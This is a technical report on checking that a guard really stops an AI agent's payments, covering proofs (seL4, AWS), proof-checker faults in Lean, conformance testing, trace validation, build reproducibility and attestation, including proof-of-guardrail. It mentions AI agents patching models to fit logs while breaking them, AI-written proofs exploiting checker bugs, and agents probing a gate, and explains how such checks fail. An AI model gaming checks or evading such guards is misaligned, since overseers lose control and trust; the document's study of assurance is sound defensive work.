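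Heiser puts the original proof of seL4's C code at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines, or more than 23 lines of proof for each of the 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Huang and colleagues list 31.2 person-years for seL4, which presumably includes later proofs, and six for the verified C compiler CompCert.

Heiser also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification four times as long would take sixteen times the work. Dividing it into four independent parts could in theory reduce that to four times, though Heiser calls this highly optimistic. A guard as small as the payment example would take far less work to verify than a kernel, but the work would grow quickly if its developers kept adding features.

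### Which seL4 configurations have proofs

The seL4 proofs apply to particular combinations of processor, board and settings. A supplier who says that a product "uses seL4, which is formally verified" has not said which combination it uses. The table below draws on seL4's *Verified Configurations*, dated May 2026, and later announcements.

| Configuration | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary code |
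|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved, except an optimised shortcut | proved | announced in 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | proved | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | proved, except an optimised shortcut | not listed | not listed |

Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of this work, announced the proof for the real-time version on 29 June and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August. The status of the binary proof for RISC-V is less clear. Heiser (2021) announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* includes it, but the list of configurations mentions a binary proof only for the 32-bit Arm board. An assessor relying on it should ask for the exact version and build settings.

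Heiser points out that the proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Most servers have many cores, and the proofs do not cover one copy of seL4 running on all of them.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and roughly 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct, that caches are handled correctly, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. A forum answer, *Which code is verified?*, explains that no C code can be left out of the verification by accident, because every function has a proof or an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel.

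Device access to memory matters most for a host with a network connection. Many devices, including network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's protection. The proofs assume that no such device is present or that none misbehaves. On a host that breaks this assumption, a faulty network driver could make the card overwrite the guard. Hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches, but none of the verified configurations accounts for that hardware.

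The security theorems also depend on how engineers set up the system. For integrity, isolated components must not have write access to each other. If an engineer gives the agent's process a capability to write to the guard's memory, the kernel will correctly let the agent change the guard. On some configurations, a verified program sets up the access rights from a written description, and the seL4 project has proved that the result matches the description, but somebody still has to check that the description keeps the components isolated.

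Assumptions like these have failed in practice. Murray and van Oorschot report that the seL4 team completed its confidentiality proof in November 2012 and warned that the kernel might fail to clear some part of the processor that the model left out. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a part on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. A program could have used it to signal to another program, even though the kernel was supposed to isolate the two.

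A more serious case came to light in July 2026. The seL4 16.0.0 release notes (seL4, 2026) describe a cache-handling fault that let a program with certain rights crash the whole system. It affected all previous versions on 32-bit Arm in the usual mode. Verified configurations were affected too, because the proofs assume that cache handling is correct. Heiser had written in March that verification rules out kernel crashes, though he stated the assumptions earlier in the same article. On the payment host, such a crash would stop the guard along with everything else, but a payment already sent to an outside service would continue.

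The seL4 project's overall record still suggests that proof reduces defects. The project reports no functional defect in the verified code since 2009, over more than 15 years of testing and use, but at least small defects in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations. This is the project's own count, and it omits any defect that nobody has noticed. The comparison is still informative because the same people wrote both kinds of code. seL4 (2025) reported another crash that affected only unverified x86 configurations and had been present from version 4 to version 13. For the latest release, 17.0.0, the project audited the code outside the proofs and again recommended that users upgrade for security reasons.

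### Proved components at Amazon Web Services

The authorization engine at Amazon Web Services decides whether a customer's policies permit a request to a cloud service, about a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how Chakarov and colleagues replaced the old Java engine. They wrote a new one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, proved that it met a specification, and translated it into Java for use.

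The proof could not show that the specification matched the behaviour customers relied on, which the old engine had defined in practice. The engineers therefore compared the old and new engines on about 10^15 samples from production before deploying the new one in 2024. The proof still covers only the engine's decisions, not whether each cloud service requests and enforces them.

AWS has also put a proved isolation component into service. The announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small Rust program that separates customers' virtual machines from each other and from the hypervisor, the software that runs them. It sits beneath the hypervisor, so the separation does not depend on that much larger program being correct. A payment host could use the same arrangement, with a small proved component between the payment service and everything else.

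### Faults in verified systems

Outside auditors have found the same division between proved and unproved code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems in which several servers cooperate to store data. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the layer that connects the proved code to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. Over more than eight months, they also searched specifically for errors in the protocols that keep the servers consistent and found none. Such errors are common in unverified systems of this kind, even mature ones.

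Several of the bugs would matter on a payment host. One system, Chapar, relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but it used a protocol that can, so it applied duplicate updates again. Another, Verdi, separated commands with line breaks but did not check client data for them, so one request could become several. Verdi could also crash in code generated from a verified function, because the proof did not cover the function's memory use.

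The third system, IronFleet, had the least unverified code and no bugs in its connecting layer. But its specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check for duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the property part of the guarantee. Both positions are reasonable, but an operator who relied on the verification would have had no proof that each payment would go out only once.

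The study covered only three prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed. Still, its results suggest looking for bugs in the connecting layers and similar parts, which usually amounted to a few hundred lines. A testing toolkit aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

In a larger test, on compilers, Csmith's developers used it to generate random C programs and look for cases in which compilers produce wrong code. Their 2011 paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, included CompCert, a compiler with a proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning. The seL4 project quotes the finding that, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Csmith had found errors in CompCert too, but in its unverified front end.

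An experiment from April 2026 repeated this kind of test on a program written by AI agents. Ten agents had built and proved lean-zip, a data compression library, using Lean, which is also a programming language. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code would not appear verified, and gave it to another AI agent to attack. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105.8 million executions in total.

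It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip, because the part that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything, used a size stated in the file without checking it. The runtime fault was more serious because it affected other Lean programs too, and a correction was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

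The result is weaker evidence for the proofs than one might expect from the number of executions. The tools in the experiment mainly looked for memory errors and crashes, and Lean already prevents most memory errors in programs written in it, with or without theorems. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so a user who cares about file size or compatibility needs other theorems.

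### When the proof checker is wrong

An assessor who relies on a supplier's machine-checked proof must also trust the checker. In Lean, that mainly means trusting the kernel, a small component that checks every proof, however it was produced. Brossard (2026) reported in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the kernel could accept a proof of a false statement, such as 0 = 1. It could therefore also have accepted a false proof that a host never pays after a stop.

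A project published on 25 July 2026 revealed the fault. It claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and its proof was accepted by both Lean and Nanoda, a separate checker written by other people. A researcher traced the problem to the kernel on 28 July, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day, which was available in the next day's test version. All versions of Lean up to 4.31.0 had the fault, and Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with a corrected kernel.

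A different fault, outside the kernel, appeared in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text function whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. The company's researchers combined the two results to derive a contradiction, which they used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean team corrected the underlying memory error within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault, and version 4.34.0-rc1 fixes it.

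An assessor can detect misuse of the September fault by having Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem. The list for the false Fermat proof includes an assumption that shows the proof relied on compiled code. The same check would not have exposed the July fault, because Lean listed no assumptions for the forged proofs.

Neither fault gives much reason to doubt a proof written in good faith, since exploiting the kernel fault took deliberate work. The risk is greater if the supplier benefits from a false result, or if the proof was written by an AI system whose only goal was to get the checker to accept it. De Moura expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding such faults. The assessor should ask for the proof files, not just a report that the check succeeded, run them through a corrected version of the checker in a clean environment, and read the theorem and its assumptions.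 A person can also check a short argument by hand, such as the induction for the payment guard.

The seL4 proofs use another checker, Isabelle/HOL, which also requires users to trust only a small amount of code. The project advises worrying more about assumptions about hardware and unproved code than about the checker. The record so far supports this advice, because the faults that reached verified seL4 configurations arose where those assumptions failed.

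### What the proof leaves to other methods

All three faulty hosts from the start of the report could pass a refinement proof, because their source code follows the table in every cell. A refinement proof shows only that the source code follows the model. A binary proof extends this to one particular compiled file. The other assumptions need a different kind of evidence.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the payment host | Evidence that could support it |
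|---|---|---|
| The specification includes what the operator cares about | it allows the same invoice to be paid twice | deliberate changes to the program that should make the proof fail |
| Unproved code around the guard behaves as the proof expects | a line break turns one payment request into two | tests of the connecting code with malformed, lost and repeated messages |
| The host runs the program in the proof | the service still runs last month's version | build records and attestation, a signed statement about which program was loaded |
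| Hardware and devices behave as the model predicts | a network card overwrites the guard's memory | inspection of device settings, and tests on the same hardware |
| Every payment goes through the guard | a script uses the key in the configuration file | a search for other routes, and removal of the key |
| Payments cease when the guard stops | the worker retries after the stop | a stop test while a payment is in progress |

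A larger proof could also cover the worker, if the engineers added the worker to the model and gave it a separate check for a stop. Even so, the proof would end at the request to the payment service, whose code belongs to another company.

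## Testing whether the program behaves like the model

Few suppliers can show a refinement proof. A conformance test also provides evidence and requires less work. A tester gives the program and the model the same inputs and compares what they do. Because the test runs the compiled program with its real libraries, it can find faults that a proof about the source code would miss. But it covers only the inputs tried, and how far the results apply to other inputs depends on what else the tester knows about the program.

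### How many tests are enough

Edward Moore of Bell Labs proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on the number of its states. Whatever inputs a tester tries, a different machine could have given the same outputs. If the payment host follows its table through 1,000 inputs, the tester still can't rule out that it counts its inputs and will make an unapproved payment at the 1,001st.

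A tester who knows an upper limit on the number of states in the program can build a complete set of tests. If the program stays within that limit and passes every test, it behaves like the model on all input sequences, however long. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed how to build such a set, using what engineers now call the W-method.

For the payment host, each test starts from a fresh host in *running* and has three parts:

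- An opening takes the model to one of its states and then gives one more input. Three states and four inputs make twelve openings, and the empty opening makes thirteen.
- A middle is any sequence of up to k inputs, where k is the number of states the program may have beyond those in the model. That many inputs are enough to reach any extra state from the states the openings have already visited.
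- An ending shows which state the program is in. The inputs *approve, request, approve* produce one payment from *running*, two from *held* and none from *stopped*.

One of the thirteen tests for k = 0 is *request, stop, approve, request, approve*. Last month's version of the host fails this test because it pays at the first *approve*, even though the stop has already arrived.

Other faults need longer tests. Suppose a program releases a held payment by itself once the agent has repeated its request three times. It needs two more states than the model to count the repeats. It passes every test for k = 0 and k = 1, but with k = 2 the tester sends four requests in a row and sees the payment released.

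| Extra states (k) | Middle sequences | Tests, at most | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 seconds |
| 1 | 5 | 65 | about a minute |
| 5 | 1,365 | 17,745 | about 5 hours |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 18,175,313 | about 7 months |

With four inputs, the number of middle sequences is 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵏ, so each extra state roughly quadruples the work. Some of the tests are duplicates, so the third column gives a maximum.

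The W-method assumes that the tester controls every input, that the host can return to its starting state, and that the same inputs always give the same outputs. The worker that retries payments breaks the first assumption because it also responds to payment service failures and the passage of time. If the tester adds these two as inputs, the number of middle sequences for ten extra states rises to 72,559,411.

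### What justifies a limit on the states

The limit has to come from knowledge of how the program works, because it can't be established by passing tests, however many there are. In the guard from the previous section, only the variables `pending` and `stopped` keep their values between inputs. If the guard treats every action alike, these variables have four combinations, one more than the model has states, and 65 tests are enough. Somebody must still read the code to confirm that no counter, cache, file or background thread also affects later behaviour. The method suits small components, because nobody can give a useful limit for a complete host with an operating system and a database.

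The claim that a program treats every action alike also needs an argument. Dubray (2026) gives one in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* for the payment software he built for his own restaurant. His model contains one order, one transfer and two amounts. The code checks identifiers only for presence and equality, and it compares amounts only to check whether the approved amount is less than the amount due. Adding more identifiers or amounts to the model would therefore add no new behavior within a single payment attempt.

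The argument does not cover a second attempt, so Dubray built another model with two attempts. Using it, Dubray found that staff at the counter could retry a payment while the software was still recovering the first one, and the customer could pay twice.

### Choosing a procedure

For most software, either the limit is unknown or the complete set of tests is too large. Engineers then have three main options, depending on how much of the program they can control and observe.

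| Procedure | What it requires | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing: generate inputs, run the program and the model on each, compare the answers | a model that runs, and a good generator of inputs | components with varied inputs, such as a policy engine |
| Exhaustive comparison: try every operation in every state of a small version of the problem | a program whose state the tester can set up and read | a small guard |
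| Trace validation: record what the system does and check whether the model allows it | logs that contain the relevant events | systems with several machines or threads, whose timing the tester cannot control |

### Random tests of Cedar

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services. An application sends the Cedar engine a user's request to perform an action, and the engine returns *allow* or *deny*. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that they wrote the engine twice. They wrote a short model in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a policy forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. The production engine, which they wrote separately in Rust, has about ten times as many lines.

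Every day, the team generates random policies, user data and requests and compares the two versions' answers. Each kind of test runs for six hours. The team chose that length arbitrarily, but by then the tests reach little new code. In Cedar's current process, about 100 million random tests run each night, and the team publishes a release only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

Disselkoen and colleagues report 21 bugs from random testing. Ten appeared as disagreements between the model and the Rust code. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the model or the code. In one case, a Rust library accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected, and the team replaced the library. In another, the model rejected a valid address. The model and the code also computed the length of a text differently, because "length" can mean bytes or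 characters, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it was confusing.

Property tests found the other eleven bugs. These tests check that the production code follows a rule, without comparing it with a model. For example, printing a policy and reading it back must give the same policy. Property tests therefore work for the part of Cedar that reads policies, which has no model.

The team also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator almost never produced, three involved malformed input that it did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the missed bugs affected the `in` operation, which policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. An error there could give somebody the wrong access, and many successful tests had not revealed this one.

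Much of the work therefore goes into the generator. If it creates policies and data independently, most policies refer to users or attributes that do not exist, and the tests mainly exercise error handling. Cedar's generator first creates a description of the data and then generates policies to match. Even so, in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%. The tests had achieved full line coverage, meaning that they had executed every line of the targeted code, but this did not show that the inputs were good. An assessor should ask what the generated inputs looked like, as well as how many there were.

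A useful generator for the payment host would often produce a second request during a pause, an approval after a stop, and two requests for the same invoice. If it chose invoice numbers at random from a million, it would hardly ever test a duplicate.

### Exhaustive comparison of SoundGate

Khan's SoundGate is a small Rust program that releases, holds or refuses each effect submitted to it. An automatic checker failed to verify the deployed code directly because it could not handle Rust's standard collections, so Khan proved properties of a model instead and compared the model with the code.

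The exhaustive comparison uses two runs with two effects each, so the gate can reach 729 states. In each state, the tester can perform 20 operations: submit any of the four effects with or without a need for approval, approve or reject any of them, and cancel or close either run. The test harness tried all 20 in every state, 14,580 transitions in total, and compared the program's answer and stored state with the model's. It found no differences. It also ran all 3.2 million sequences of five operations and again found none.

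Because the harness reads the gate's state directly, it doesn't need the endings that the W-method uses to identify a state. The comparison is complete for two runs and two effects, with operations handled one at a time, as long as the harness compares all the gate state that affects later answers. If the gate also kept a hidden counter, the harness could visit all 729 states without reaching the count that triggers a wrong answer.

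The program could still behave differently from the model on a larger problem, for instance when a table in memory has to grow. Khan therefore ran random sequences with eight runs and six effect keys, 12 million operations in all, and again found no difference.

### What 12 million successes mean

Such a result is commonly interpreted with the rule of three. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 12 million operations, the bound is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one divergence in four million operations.

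The bound holds only for operations drawn the way the harness drew them. An attacker, or an agent looking for a way around the gate, will choose other sequences. Khan states this condition and describes the result as evidence from testing rather than a proof.

The operations are also not fully independent, because they came in 200,000 sequences with an average of 60 each. Treating each sequence as one trial gives a bound of 3/200,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per sequence. A fault that appears only after several hundred operations could be certain to occur in a long-running service and still be absent from these tests. (The same arithmetic helps to decide how many stop tests a running host needs, which a later section covers.)

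### Would the tests have noticed a fault?

A test that never fails may be unable to detect errors. Mutation testing checks for this by adding small errors to the program and rerunning the tests. Khan made five such changes to SoundGate, including swapping the release and reject decisions, reversing the check for duplicates and weakening the check for cancelled runs. The exhaustive comparison detected four. Only Loom, a tool that tries every order in which a few threads can run, detected the fifth, which was the timing-dependent change described earlier.

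Detecting all five errors is encouraging, but Khan chose them, all at points where the gate makes its decisions. The result shows that the tests detect errors of those kinds, but it can't be used to estimate how many faults remain.

The detailed account of the verification describes two real defects. In the first, an agent could resubmit a held effect and declare that it needed no approval. The gate released the effect but kept the old entry, so a later approval would have released it again. On the payment host, this would mean an unapproved payment followed by a duplicate. A random test that checked the gate against its own rules found this defect. The second defect was the late rejection mentioned earlier, which left an effect recorded as both released and rejected. Elsewhere, the same paper names two different defects, one in effect keys shared between runs and one in the order of steps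 when the gate clears old records. The total may therefore be four, and an assessor who relies on the count should ask how many there were.

The late rejection also shows that comparing a program with its model can miss an error they share. A model checker, a tool that explores a model's reachable states, found the defect in the model because it was checking the rule that no effect may be both released and rejected. A separate proof tool flagged the same step in its own version of the model. The code evidently had the same error, so comparing it with the models would have shown no difference.

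Khan also sent 180,000 malformed messages to the running gate, and none caused a release. This test covers the connecting code, where Cedar's tests had missed several bugs. A later section discusses whether every effect reaches the gate.

### Checking logs against the model

Random testing is harder on a system with several servers, because the result depends on when messages arrive and which server fails. With trace validation, engineers don't have to control these conditions. They add statements to the program that log its steps, run it, and check whether the model allows the logged steps.

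In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) checked logs from CCF, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, against a model. CCF keeps copies of one ledger on several servers and uses a protocol to ensure that they agree on its contents. The team described this protocol in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps. A checker goes through each log line by line and allows only model steps that match the current line. The log passes if at least one path through the model reaches the end of the log.

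On the payment host, the log *request, approve, payment, stop* would pass, but *request, approve, stop, payment* would fail because the original table has no step that produces a payment after a stop.

The CCF team found six serious bugs through work that included trace validation, model checking and close reading of the code. Five could have broken the agreement between servers, and one could have left the system unable to continue. In one case, trace validation showed that when a server refused an update, the code could lower the leader's record of what that server had copied, whereas the model left the record unchanged. The team changed one line of the model to match the code. A simulation of the revised model then produced a sequence of 34 states in which the leader treated entries as final too early, and a test on the real program confirmed the fault.

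Existing tests had triggered another of the bugs without failing, because they checked only particular results at particular points, and those results looked correct. Trace validation compared every logged step with the model and rejected the output of the same tests.

Production use had not revealed the faults either. The program counted votes wrongly if the operators replaced several servers at once, but they had happened to add and remove servers one at a time. A good operating record is evidence about the inputs the system has received so far.

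Howard and colleagues had previously corrected errors that existed only in their model, while the program contained other errors that they could not find by checking the model. Making trace validation work for the main protocol took about two engineer-months, including improvements to the checker. A second, simpler model took about a week.

When several threads work at once, a program can record when each operation began and ended, but not always exactly when it took effect. In *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026), the checker searches for an ordering of the operations that fits both the recorded intervals and the model.

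Suppose an operator's stop call starts at 0 milliseconds and ends at 20, and an approval that leads to a payment starts at 10 and ends at 30. The two overlap, so the checker may place the approval first, and the log passes. If the approval started at 25 milliseconds instead, the checker would have to place it after the stop, and the log would fail. A slow stop call therefore makes the check more lenient, because more approvals overlap with it.

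Recording the times can also hide a fault. Processors reorder memory operations, and reading the clock between two operations prevents some of this reordering. OmniLink therefore has a mode that times a whole burst of operations together, so that faults caused by reordering can still occur during the test. The method detected known and deliberately inserted bugs in the systems its developers tried. It also found a new bug in a research data structure, and the structure's designers confirmed it.

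### Logs that omit the relevant event

Some events are not logged. When the network loses a message in CCF, no server records the loss, so the team allowed the model to lose messages at any step. Without this allowance, correct logs would have failed the check. But it also gives a log more ways to pass, because a log with gaps is compatible with many possible histories and passes if the model allows any one of them.

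The omission is more serious if the missing event is the one the claim forbids, such as the worker's late payment on a host that logs only the guard's decisions. Hackett and colleagues note that missing log statements can make validation fail if they leave later changes unexplained. Validation would fail this way on the payment host if the log also included the account balance, because the balance would drop with no recorded payment. It is better to take the payment events from the payment service's own records.

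### Models that pass because they allow too much

Trace validation checks that the model allows what the program did, so a model that allows everything passes on every log. Hackett and colleagues consider a precise but wrong model more useful than a permissive one, because the wrong model produces a failure that somebody can investigate.

This matters more now that AI agents write models. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents read a program, write a TLA+ model of it, add the log statements and repair the model when a log doesn't match it. The agents tended to make repairs that fitted the log and little else, such as removing conditions, adding steps that were always possible, or copying values from the log into the model.

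An agent repaired a model of Kudu-Raft, which also keeps copies of a log on several servers, by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever an update arrived. All the recorded traces then passed, but the model now allowed a delayed message to delete entries that were already final. The correct repair deleted entries only if they conflicted with the update. Specula detected the error by checking the agent's repaired model against a rule that no two servers may have different final entries in the same place.

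Cheng and colleagues use validation to reject models that are too strict for the recorded behaviour, and the rules to reject models that are too loose. A broken rule can mean a bad model or a real bug, so Specula then tries to reproduce the failure in the program. The developers report 249 bugs in 48 systems and say they reproduced all of them in code. They had reported 89 to the projects, which had confirmed 68. These figures show that the method finds bugs, but they do not measure how closely the models fit the programs.

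If the payment host's log with the late payment fails, an engineer may reasonably add the worker to the model as a separate step. The log then passes because the model describes the host more accurately. But the claim "no payment after stop" is no longer true of the model, and the supplier will only discover this by checking the claim again. An assessor should ask whether the supplier repeated all the property checks after the last change to the model. The assessor can also run a quick test by moving a payment in a good log to after the stop and seeing whether the checker rejects the log.

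### When the code, the model and the emulator share an error

Dubray tested his restaurant's payment software against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. Model checking had shown that if staff cancelled a payment while the request to create it was still on its way, there was nothing yet to cancel. The payment then appeared on the terminal, and the customer could still pay, although the till showed the order as cancelled. Dubray reproduced this failed cancellation by running the unmodified code against the emulator.

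The emulator was less reliable as evidence of how the payment company's service behaves. When software repeats a payment request with the same identifying key, the service refuses the duplicate and reports the existing payment. Dubray's code read the payment's number from a particular field of the reply, and the emulator put it there. When Dubray sent one duplicate request to the company's real test service, the reply lacked that field and instead contained the number inside a web link and a text message.

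The code that handled duplicates could therefore never run as intended against the real service. A more general error handler would run instead and leave a record for later recovery, so one of the faults he had found could not occur in the way the model predicted. All 101 recorded steps had matched his reference model, and another million runs against the emulator would have matched too. By the rule of three, those runs would have put a very low upper bound on the rate of mismatches, but only for the code running against the emulator, which behaved differently from the real service.

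Such an error was more likely because the parts had a common origin. The code and the emulator came from the same project, and AI models from one family wrote the payment code, audited it and built the formal models. Agreement between parts with a common source is weaker evidence than agreement between parts that different people wrote from different information.

For the payment host, the tester can send a duplicate payment, a cancelled payment and a malformed request to the payment company's test service and record the replies. The emulator should then return the same replies, and the team should repeat the conformance tests using those replies. Dubray notes that the test service may differ from the live one, and he limits his finding to the version of the interface that his software uses.

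## Establishing which program is running on the host

Proofs and conformance tests apply to a particular program, but the host may be running a different one. The payment host, for example, still runs last month's version. To rule this out, an assessor has to show first that the binary, a file of machine code, was compiled from the reviewed source code, and then that the process in service is running that binary.

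### From source code to binary

The most direct evidence for the first connection is a reproducible build. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. The assessor compiles the guard and computes a hash, a short value calculated from the whole resulting file. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash. If the assessor's hash equals that of the supplier's file, both files came from the same code, provided the compiler worked correctly.

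Many builds fail this comparison even though nobody has tampered with the program. Build tools write the current date or the name of the build folder into the file, or pack its parts in whatever order the disk returns them. Until the developers remove these differences, the assessor cannot tell from a mismatch whether anyone has changed the program.

A supplier without reproducible builds can offer a signed build record instead. The build service records the source code version, the build instructions and the hash of the resulting file, then signs the record. The assessor can check the signature and the hash but has to trust the build service. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds discovered in 2020, malware on a build machine replaced a source file during the build. The malware left the repository unchanged, and the company signed the infected updates as usual. A build record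 from that machine could have contained the correct source code version and the hash of a file with a back door. An independent build from the repository would have produced a different file.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Two independent builds can match and both be wrong if they use the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson showed how in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He changed a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second change. The compiler now also recognised its own source code, and inserted both changes whenever somebody compiled a new version of it. After installing this compiler, he could restore the original source code. The clean code would still produce a corrupted compiler, and no source file would contain a trace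 of the attack.

A compiler like this could recognise the payment guard and leave out the instruction that empties `pending` on a stop. The supplier and the assessor would both get the same faulty guard, so their hashes would match. Thompson added that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could conceal the same kind of change.

David Wheeler published a reply in 2005 under the name diverse double-compiling. To test a compiler A whose source code is available, the tester needs a second compiler T from a different origin:

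1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, B, should behave as A's source code describes, although its machine code differs from A's because T translates programs in its own way.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden change, compiling its source code with A reproduces A. B has the same source code, so C should be identical to A. If A contains a hidden change and T does not, B and C don't contain it, so C differs from A.

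T may have faults, or even be malicious in other ways, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly. The compilers must also always give the same output for the same input, or the comparison can fail even when A matches its source. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code for back doors. Wheeler later applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, in his doctoral dissertation (2009). The seL4 project's binary proof is another way to avoid trusting the compiler.

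### Public logs of released binaries

A supplier could give the assessor a good binary and run a different one for a particular customer. A public log makes this harder to hide. The supplier adds the hash of every release to an append-only list, and customers' software will not connect to a program whose hash isn't listed. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' data. Apple also gives researchers a virtual environment for checking its claims.

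WhatsApp has a similar arrangement for Private Processing, which lets an AI model summarise users' messages without revealing them to Meta. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that Meta submits the hash of each new binary to a log run by Cloudflare, which signs it. The user's phone checks for that signature before connecting. Users have to trust Cloudflare not to remove or alter entries, because the log isn't a Merkle tree, a data structure that would let outsiders detect such changes by calculation.

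Someone also has to examine what the log lists. Meta releases the binaries to eligible researchers, but it can withhold a binary, typically for up to 90 days, if that binary contains a security fix that another vendor has not yet announced. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. A malicious release could therefore serve users for some time before an outsider could find it.

### One attestation, step by step

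Hashes, build records and logs all identify a file. Attestation connects the file to a running program. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator, and can sign a statement about what it loaded. For the payment guard, an attestation would go like this:

1. The assessor builds the guard from the reviewed source code and calculates the hash that the TEE should record for it.
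2. The operator starts the guard inside the TEE. Before the guard's first instruction runs, the platform hashes what it has loaded and stores the result where neither the guard nor the administrator can change it.
3. The assessor connects and sends a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The guard creates a new pair of keys and asks the platform for a statement. The statement contains the stored hash, the random number, the guard's public key and the version of the processor's firmware. The platform signs it with a key certified by the chip manufacturer or cloud provider.
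5. The assessor checks the signature and its certificates, confirms that the firmware is recent enough and the random number is the right one, and compares the stored hash with the one from step 1.
6. The assessor uses the public key in the statement to set up an encrypted connection, which only the attested guard can complete.

If the host is still running last month's version, the hashes in step 5 differ. The random number stops the supplier from presenting an old statement. The public key stops the supplier from obtaining a genuine statement from a good guard and then connecting the assessor to another program.

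The guard also needs an operating system, and measured boot extends the hash to cover it. In Meta's system, the processor's hash covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small startup program. The startup program contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it. Software in that file system then checks the application before loading it. If someone changes the file system, that first check fails. If they also change the hash in the startup program to match, the processor's hash changes, and the user's phone refuses to connect.

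Step 1 is often impossible for part of the system. *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, an evaluation of rented cloud machines by the security firm CENSUS, reports that the attestation covered firmware whose source code was not available. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is the vendor's usual version, but not what it does.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

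Users of an AI agent can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can use attestation to prove that the guardrail runs without revealing the agent. The developer starts a public wrapper program containing the guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hashes the program. The wrapper then loads the private agent and passes its inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For each response, the TEE signs a statement containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the user's message and the response. The user can check this statement to confirm that the response came from the wrapper.

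The team built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The verification step detected every change, which confirms that the team connected the hashes and signatures correctly. The trials did not test whether an agent could interfere with an unmodified wrapper from inside.

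The proof added 34% to response times on average. This appears to be the mean of two increases implied by the published timings, about 41% for a content-safety guardrail and 28% for a slower one that checks facts. Signing a statement took about a tenth of a second, and most of the delay came from encryption and network proxies. The machine also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, because the whole guardrail system has to fit in protected memory.

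The content-safety guardrail used Llama Guard 3 to classify text as safe or unsafe. It detected 54% of the unsafe items (recall), and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe (precision), giving an F1 score of 0.56. The guardrail would therefore let through about 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and each could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A dishonest developer could get more through by using the public code to search for harmful responses that pass. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

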